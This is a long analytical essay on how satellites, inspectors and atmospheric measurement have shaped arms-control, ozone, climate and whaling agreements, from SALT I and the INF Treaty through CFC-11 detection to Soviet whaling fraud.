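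By 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, so Moscow would have had good reason to refuse one even with perfect satellites. Costs also pushed both governments towards a deal. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles to get through Soviet defences. He wrote that Moscow would feel compelled to respond, and that both countries would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The two governments wanted a deal in 1972 because of parity and expense, and satellites let them make one without inspectors, whom Moscow still refused to admit.

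The negotiators also limited SALT I to what satellites could see, so it counted launchers but not warheads. The 1964 proposal had covered the characteristics of weapons, which only inspectors could have checked. The agreements referred to the satellites only as "national technical means", and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The historian Dwayne Day notes in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* that both countries had operated spy satellites for more than a decade without discussing them publicly. Washington did not officially admit to having any until 1978. During the talks, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate to stop describing Soviet weapons in front of Ogarkov's civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them.

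Satellites could not photograph the warheads inside a missile, and both countries took advantage of this by fitting several to each one. Their stocks of long-range warheads grew by thousands over the next decade. Senator Stuart Symington complained early in 1972 that the administration was using the talks to push Congress into buying more weapons. SALT I was a real achievement because it prevented a race in missile defences and the digging of thousands more silos, but the two sides continued to compete in warheads.

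### Whether satellites prevent wars

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for a wider effect on peace by comparing pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They found that serious military disputes, meaning those with many casualties, were less likely when either the potential attacker or the target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it was not necessarily large.

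In an article for the Lowy Institute, the two political scientists say the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They also explain why spying from orbit should differ from other spying. An ordinary spy is useless once the enemy knows about him, so a state keeps what he learns secret and may use it in an attack. A satellite still works when everyone knows it is there, so a government planning a surprise attack knows that its victim will probably see the troops gathering. A government that expects to see such preparations also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

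Until the mid-1970s, however, only the United States and the Soviet Union had such satellites. For those years the study largely compares pairs that included a superpower with pairs that did not, and its measure of national power may not fully account for the other ways the superpowers differed. China, the next to launch one, also had nuclear weapons, so the effect attributed to satellites may be due to nuclear weapons instead.

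In January 2022, Early and Gartzke applied their argument to the Russian troops massing around Ukraine. They wrote in Good Authority that satellites had made surprise impossible, so Russia would need a large invasion, and that its size might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. He invaded the next month. Their claim is about averages, so one war does not refute it, and they had warned that satellites cannot reveal a government's motives. But Putin seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, and satellites cannot show a country's willingness to fight, which is the kind of private information that Fearon thinks leads to war.

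The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear weapons easier to destroy. Countries protect these weapons mainly by hardening them in deep concrete silos or by hiding them on submarines and mobile trucks. Accurate missiles have made hardening less useful. Radar satellites that work at night and through cloud, together with drones and fast computers, are now making the weapons harder to hide, so a sensor that can count a rival's mobile missiles for a treaty can also help destroy them.

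If Lieber and Press are right, satellites are subject to the transparency–security trade-off, contrary to the assumption in Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I. But an attacker needs to know far more than a treaty monitor, because a monitor can add up sightings over months while an attacker must find every missile at the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one at a given time. On average the enemy would miss five, and its chance of finding them all would be about 0.6 per cent. If the country had only ten missiles, that chance would be about 60 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent, and a single breakthrough in radar could make that false, but it suggests that better sensors threaten small arsenals much more than large ones.

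A country with a small arsenal can protect itself by building more missiles. Perkovich writes that China is rapidly expanding its missile force partly so that enough of it would survive an American attack. The better sensors that made it easier to limit two large arsenals may therefore be encouraging China to enlarge its own.

### Inspectors for small missiles

Each side needed inspectors on the ground as well as satellites to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, usually called the INF Treaty. The missiles it banned were small and travelled on trucks that could move at night, so neither side could be sure from satellites alone that none remained and that nobody was making more.

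In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials gradually realised that this would let Soviet inspectors visit American factories that made stealth aircraft and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA even suggested having no inspections at all.

In the second round, American officials designed a narrower system in which inspectors would watch the exit of a single missile factory in each country. A sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type but reveal nothing else about it. American inspectors spent 13 years outside a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which still produced a larger, permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one. The sensor did more for this treaty than a more powerful satellite could have done. Other inspectors watched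 the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles. Cheating remained possible because nobody could inspect every shed in the Soviet Union, but a hidden force would have needed crews, training and tests that were likely to give it away.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about secrecy. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army without weakening the country.

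START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, relied on both satellites and inspectors. Mobile missiles could usually stay hidden, but up to seven times a year either side could ask the other to open its garages or roll out its launchers so that satellites could count them. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that concealed their design. These inspections allowed the two governments to limit warheads, which SALT I had not done.

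### Political upheaval and the INF Treaty

Vaynman gives politics more of the credit for the INF Treaty, because Reagan's troubles at home and the new leaders in Moscow had made each side less sure of its beliefs about the other. She argues that, in general, rivals are most likely to agree when something makes them doubt what they believe about each other. Each rival only has to stop being sure that the other will cheat, and doesn't have to decide that the other has become friendly.

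In an invented example, a state gains 4 from a deal that its rival keeps and loses 6 from one that its rival secretly breaks. The state loses 1 by allowing inspections, in money and exposed secrets, but they catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from a broken deal to 1. If the state thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, it refuses any deal, because it would lose 1.5 on average even with inspections. If it is unsure and puts the chance at 50 per cent, it would lose 1 on average from a deal without inspections but gain 0.5 from a deal with them. If it thinks cheating is only 10 per cent likely, it does best with a deal that has no inspections. Vaynman adds that when states that used to trust each other become uncertain, they write down their informal understandings and add light checks, such as exchanges of data.

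The example also suggests that Vaynman's explanation and the technological one complement each other. If inspections cut the loss from cheating only to 4, a deal with a 50 per cent chance of cheating would lose 1 on average, and a change of leader would rescue it only by making the rival seem much more trustworthy. The state would sign without inspections only if it put the chance of cheating at 40 per cent or less, but the inspections in the example raise that limit to 60 per cent. Better monitoring widens the range of suspicion in which rivals can agree, and political change moves them into it. Both had happened by 1987, when the factory sensor was new and Gorbachev had recently become Soviet leader.

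Vaynman's claim is hard to test on a single case, because there is some upheaval in one government or the other almost every year. The Soviet Union had three new leaders between 1982 and 1985, and no treaty followed until the third had been in power for more than two years.

### Germs, gas and Iraq

Missiles are large and have few civilian uses, which makes them easier to monitor than biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Satellites are little help, because a plant that grows anthrax can look exactly like one that makes vaccines. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but still built up Biopreparat, its secret weapons organisation.

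In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the next decade negotiating over inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that visits would probably miss a careful cheat while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and its own germ-weapon defences. This is one of the clearest cases of the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, because an inspector would have had to see a great deal inside each laboratory to learn very little about weapons.

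The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors. An army needs poison gas by the tonne, which requires large plants and stores. The chemical industry helped design inspections it could accept, and a host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023 while inspectors watched.

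The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped states from using smaller quantities of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Perkovich notes that Russia has used chemical weapons in assassinations. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none has ever done so. Even so, the treaty did not collapse. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Syria's violations did not lead other states to take up chemical weapons.

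Governments tried their most intrusive inspections in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it complied. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and most governments concluded that it was hiding weapons. But American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, mostly in secret.

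Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was trying to hide himself from the inspectors. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and inspectors who could go anywhere might learn where he slept and who guarded him. He had reason to worry. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on his security services, which American and British forces had bombed in December 1998. Some investigators believed instead that Saddam deliberately left doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, though he could easily have had both motives.

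Western suspicion was also reasonable. Iraq lied at first, and did not admit that it had made biological weapons until 1995, when the man who had run its weapons programmes defected. Because it had destroyed its stocks secretly, it could not later prove that they were gone.

Coe and Vaynman go further and say the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. The last months before the invasion make this doubtful. From November 2002, new UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections, including at presidential palaces, and found no stocks of banned weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, before they had finished. The month before, Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Security Council satellite photographs of a "decontamination vehicle" beside a supposed chemical bunker. The vehicle was probably an ordinary water truck. The photographs were accurate, but analysts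 interpreted them to fit their existing belief that Iraq had banned weapons.

### How the missile treaties ended

Between 2002 and 2026, every major limit on American and Russian nuclear missiles ended, as did a treaty that had put a version of Eisenhower's Open Skies idea into practice.

| Treaty | How the parties monitored it | How it ended | Main reason given in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Their own satellites and radars | The United States left in 2002 | It wanted defences against states such as Iran and North Korea |
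| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Inspectors until 2001, then their own intelligence | The United States left in 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
| **Open Skies Treaty, 1992** | Unarmed flights over each other's territory, which were the purpose of the treaty | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | Russia had restricted some of the flights |
| **New START, 2010** | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections | It expired on 5 February 2026 | Russia had stopped carrying it out, and a new deal should include China |

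Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, long before the treaty expired. Both sides suspended them because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Republic reports that he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He may have been looking for a pretext, but a country at war has obvious reasons to keep an enemy's ally away from its bases. He still promised to respect the treaty's limits.

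In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, then told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires", according to NTI. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals.

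No treaty now caps these weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this is the first time since 1972, which is not quite right, because SALT I's limits on missiles expired in 1977 and the Senate never ratified its successor, SALT II. Both governments still largely kept to the limits until 1986, while monitoring each other by satellite. They could do the same now, and Putin's offer amounted to that, but neither has formally committed to it.

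The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations had begun by December 2026. It also doubts that the dialogue promised at Shenzhen adds much, since the five oldest nuclear powers have held one since 2010 without tangible results. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and forced nobody to comply.

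### Why better satellites did not save them

Satellites improved greatly during these years. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force count of 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites in 2018, belonging to 38 countries. The number outside American control had tripled in a decade. Coe and Vaynman suggest that such advances should make arms control easier, so the treaties' collapse is a problem for their theory.

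Most of the treaties failed for reasons other than poor monitoring. The United States left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it. Monitoring of the INF Treaty worked rather well. American intelligence identified the banned Russian missile by combining evidence from two sets of tests, one at long range from a fixed launcher and one at shorter range from a mobile launcher. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but failed over the next five years to persuade it to stop. Its main remaining threat was to build such missiles itself, which some American officials wanted to do anyway because China had many and was not bound by the treaty. That made the threat a poor way to bring Russia back into compliance.

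Cheating had not ended arms control in the past. Egel and Vaynman recall that in the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty forbade. The United States complained but stayed in the treaty, and it signed the INF Treaty before the dispute was settled. The difference by 2019 was that Washington wanted the limits less.

Critics of the Open Skies Treaty argued for leaving it because the United States learned little from the flights that it couldn't learn from its own satellites. Egel and Vaynman answer that the treaty's photographs were useful because Washington could show them to anyone without revealing what its satellites can do, as it did over Ukraine in 2014. The United States could do without the flights more easily than its smaller allies, most of which had no spy satellites.

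China's rise also broke the two-sided pattern of the old treaties. The United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, and each of them sees that total as a threat. Perkovich adds that American politicians now face a heavy political backlash at home for any compromise with a foreign rival, which he traces largely to changes in the Republican Party. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly condemned Golden Dome (Gulf Today, 2026), Trump's planned missile shield, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

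Technology did play some part in the collapse. Many newer missiles can carry either nuclear or ordinary warheads, and satellite images don't show which. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, adds that software in command systems can change without any visible sign. Coe and Vaynman could fairly reply that such weapons make cheating more tempting and harder to catch, which would cancel out the gains from better cameras. But nobody is limiting the long-range missiles in silos and on submarines either, though they still make up most of the three arsenals and are as easy to count as they were in 1972.

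The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to freeze their long-range missiles and bombers now and to promise not to load more warheads on them. Satellites could check most of the freeze, but inspectors would have to check the promise about warheads. China would probably object to both. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would keep China behind, much as the one Johnson proposed in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind.

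## Measuring the atmosphere: ozone and climate agreements

Long-lived gases are easier to monitor than a rival's warheads, which inspectors can count only if the rival admits them. These gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists at a laboratory on a Hawaiian mountain can help estimate how much of a gas the world releases without asking other countries' permission or learning their military secrets. Such measurements revealed two global dangers. Governments have largely dealt with the threat to the ozone layer, but they have not yet brought global warming under control.

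### An old instrument finds the ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, in the air over the remote Atlantic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that, because nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans within a few years, while this was still a hypothesis.

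British researchers at Halley Bay in Antarctica had measured ozone since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument designed in the 1920s that compares ultraviolet wavelengths ozone absorbs strongly with others it absorbs weakly. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the ozone above Halley each October had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would form a layer three millimetres thick.

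An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had recorded the same loss. Its software flagged any reading below 180 units as a probable error, because nobody had seen such low values before, but it did not discard them, as a popular story claims. When NASA scientists examined the flagged readings in 1984, they found that a ground station at the South Pole had reported normal ozone. The station was wrong, but the scientists were still resolving the conflict when the British paper appeared. The British had far less data, but their long record from one place gave them grounds to believe a strange result. Satellite data then showed that the hole was as large as a continent.

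### The Montreal Protocol

Before the discovery, in March 1985, diplomats had signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation on ozone but set no limits. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole, and some blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions, though it had alarmed the public.

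Two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, researchers who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced that ozone fell sharply where reactive chlorine rose. Governments agreed in 1990 to abolish CFCs, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Measurement therefore contributed more to tightening the treaty than to creating it.

Three features of the agreement helped it spread:

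- **Trade rules.** Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this changed the nature of the problem. Once the largest markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, so each new member gave the rest another reason to join.
- **Money.** Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. India and China still held out until richer countries created a fund in 1990 to pay the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
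- **Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply them in about five years if there was a market. A ban would create that market, and few other firms could compete in it.

Every country has ratified the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, says members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

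### Catching the CFC-11 cheats

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, which factories had used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam still leaked the gas, but emissions should have fallen each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that the gas was disappearing from the air at only about half the earlier rate. They estimated that emissions had risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

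A slower decline could also have come from changes in high-altitude winds, which carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. But Montzka and colleagues found two signs of new emissions. The gap in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more. And after 2012 the air reaching Mauna Loa in Hawaii each autumn carried extra CFC-11 together with industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Their models suggested winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. Ross Salawitch, an outside expert, told the Associated Press (2018) that it was "rogue production".

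Matt Rigby, a co-author who had called the result surprising in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, then led a study that narrowed down the source. His team used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, which receive polluted air from the mainland on some days and clean air on others. They combined the readings with weather records and estimated that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because much of the world had no station near enough.

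Air samples could trace the emissions to a province but not to a factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers, many of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China stepped up inspections and prosecutions. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000, roughly their level before the cheating. Eastern China's emissions also returned to about their earlier level.

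The cheating went undetected for more than five years, a delay that could be disastrous in a missile treaty but did limited harm here. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years comes to 78,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of what the world released in a single year at the late-1980s peak. Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will leak for decades. The cheats were small firms breaking Chinese law, so the Chinese government could stop them without giving up anything it valued. The episode shows that public evidence can restore compliance when a government is willing to enforce the rules, but it is weaker evidence about cases where the government itself has decided to cheat.

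### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment by UN-backed scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full text is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

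One season's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and its scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

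A larger worry is a legal exemption that still lets chemical companies make ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other products. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5 per cent of production would leak. Reimann (2026) estimates that the figure is about 3.6 per cent and that the leakage could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

Atmospheric monitoring is also under strain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term ozone recovery. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members of the protocol discussed new stations in regions that have few. They could not agree on terms for the host countries and did not agree to build more stations, even though the CFC-11 case had shown them the consequences of missing stations. They also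 discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amounts in the air. They encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the protocol's scientific panel for more analysis.

### Sixty-eight years of carbon dioxide

The build-up of carbon dioxide is as well documented as any environmental problem. Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements at Mauna Loa in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. His instruments were precise enough to show the level dip each summer as northern plants grew, and within a few years they showed a steady rise. The level is now above 425 parts per million. IGCC, a yearly update by climate scientists, estimates that the world had warmed to 1.37°C above pre-industrial levels by 2025.

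Governments first set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It required industrial countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–12, but set no targets for China or India. The American Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not joining that period. Canada, which was far over its limit, withdrew in 2011. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, partly by buying credits from others, while global emissions kept rising.

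The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each one write its own pledge. Its members agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Every five years they must submit a new pledge, which is meant to be more ambitious than the last, but the agreement does not oblige them to achieve it. Every two years they must report their emissions and progress, and foreign experts review the reports. The reviews must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", so an expert can point out a gap but nobody can impose a penalty.

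Officials calculate national emissions by multiplying the fuel a country burns, or the cattle it keeps, by standard emission rates, rather than by measuring the air. Air samples are harder to use as a check on carbon dioxide totals than they were for CFC-11, which has no natural source, because plants and oceans exchange far more carbon dioxide with the air than people release. But fuel is taxed, traded and metered, so estimates of a large economy's fossil emissions are usually accurate to within several per cent. Satellites can now also find individual methane leaks. Estimates for farming and forests are much less certain. Even so, ignorance of who emits what is not the main reason for the failure to cut emissions.

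### Emissions, pledges and American membership

Greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, whose summary is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Current policies would warm the world by about 2.8°C by 2100. If countries kept all their pledges, warming would be 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The programme now expects the world to pass 1.5°C whatever governments do, and calculates that emissions must fall 45 per cent by 2035 to keep the overshoot as small as possible. New pledges from about two-thirds of countries would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

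The signs are better for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The direction is uncertain, because Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions in* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Part of the projected fall comes from an oil shock caused by the conflict in Iran.

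The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention that underlies both Kyoto and Paris. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that the US withdrawal from Paris would add 0.1°C of warming. The American government had asked UNEP to remove US data from the report, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said this was "obviously impossible". Others can still estimate a country's emissions after it leaves an agreement.

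The remaining members met in Antalya in November. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed final "pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). About 80 countries made a side pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, offer an explanation for the weakness of climate agreements based on information. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player €15. Players first proposed a group target and announced how much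 they meant to contribute, but neither was binding.

When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If a group was exactly on target, a player who held back one chip saved less than €1 and lost €15. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each hunter stays at his post if he trusts the others. Groups did about as well when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

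In other groups, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Once a group had 100 chips, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who bought it (15 cents from the lower risk plus the usual 5 cents), so the game was again a prisoner's dilemma.

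The same arithmetic shows how much the uncertainty must shrink. If the possible thresholds span R chips, an extra chip is worth €0.05 + €15/R to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only when R is less than about 16. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed markedly on either side of a dividing line. As with the detection lag, even a large improvement in knowledge can have no effect if it doesn't cross that line.

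This matches the climate record well. Governments agreed on a collective limit and then pledged far less than it required. Damage grows with each fraction of a degree, and the limit does not mark a known point where it would suddenly jump. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested a review process like the one in Paris. It led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on what they contributed. Talk has a larger effect in many other laboratory games, so the formal, written exchanges may partly explain the result.

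The experiments do not explain the ozone treaty. If uncertainty about the danger point made restraint impossible, the Montreal negotiations should have failed, because the delegates did not know the threshold either. They settled on a 50 percent cut as a compromise, before they could explain the Antarctic ozone hole, the problem's most dramatic symptom.

### The cost of substitutes

A simpler explanation is that CFCs were much cheaper to replace than fossil fuels. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American cost and benefit estimates for the two treaties. The Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained $1,363 billion by doing so. One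 academic model estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. These figures are rough, and later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but the contrast is too large to come from errors alone.

If the first estimate is even roughly right, the United States wanted to stop using CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. The treaty produced collective restraint mainly by using trade rules and a fund to bring in countries that had less to gain, such as India and China.

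Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a third group of gases, help distinguish between the explanations. They replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase them down.

| | Did negotiators know the danger point? | Substitutes | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | No | A few firms could supply them within years | Loss of trade in CFCs and some products | Almost complete phase-out |
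| **HFCs** | No, it is the same as for the climate as a whole | Available for most uses | Limits on trade in HFCs from 2033 | Production peaked in 2023 |
| **Carbon dioxide** | No | Expensive in 1997, now cheap for electricity but not for all industry | None under Kyoto or Paris | Emissions roughly level at a record high |

HFCs carry the same uncertain climate risk as carbon dioxide, yet the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production fell in 2024. The American Senate, which had voted 95–0 against the terms of Kyoto, approved the Kigali amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, and American companies that made the replacements supported it. Cheap substitutes and an existing treaty seem to have mattered more than knowing where the danger lay. Funding may become harder to find. An expert panel estimated that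 poorer countries needed $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

But policy can change what an agreement costs. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes for CFCs when it expected no regulation, and started again when it expected some. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany and other countries subsidised them and China built factories on a huge scale. No climate treaty required these national policies. According to Global Carbon Budget, two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2026 is coming from solar and wind power and electric vehicles, in a year when climate talks failed to agree on a pact.

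## Public monitoring of forests, fishing and methane

Air samples showed that someone was making banned CFC-11, but not which factories made it. Cleared forests, fishing boats and leaking gas wells are easier to locate, and almost anyone can now get satellite images of them. Before such images existed, countries that shared a natural resource mostly had to trust each other's reports, and some of these, such as the Soviet Union's reports of its whale catches, were false.

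### Soviet whaling

In 1946, 15 countries signed a convention to regulate whaling, and the International Whaling Commission began setting limits under it. Members counted and reported their own catches. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that the Soviet Union, a member, killed about 534,000 whales and did not report about 179,000 of them. In the Antarctic it killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710, and it killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, but reported only four.

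Soviet planners set each fleet a production target with little regard for how many whales were left. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and the next year's target often rose to match the catch. Two fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons between 1959 and 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand then closed because whalers there could no longer find enough whales.

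The false reports also led the commission to make a harmful decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum legal length to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which were in fact more depleted. According to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, the fleets falsified their figures for eight of the 12 species they hunted there, and overreported some legal catches to hide illegal ones.

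Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954. A secret Soviet report from 1961 shows why Moscow resisted. According to the report, 60 per cent of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and the fleets would lose all of that catch if observers came aboard. Soviet delegates first refused to discuss observers until every Antarctic whaling country had rejoined the convention, then until the countries had ratified their national quotas, and then until they had renegotiated them. Observers began work in 1972, but even then the Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's observers. Some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

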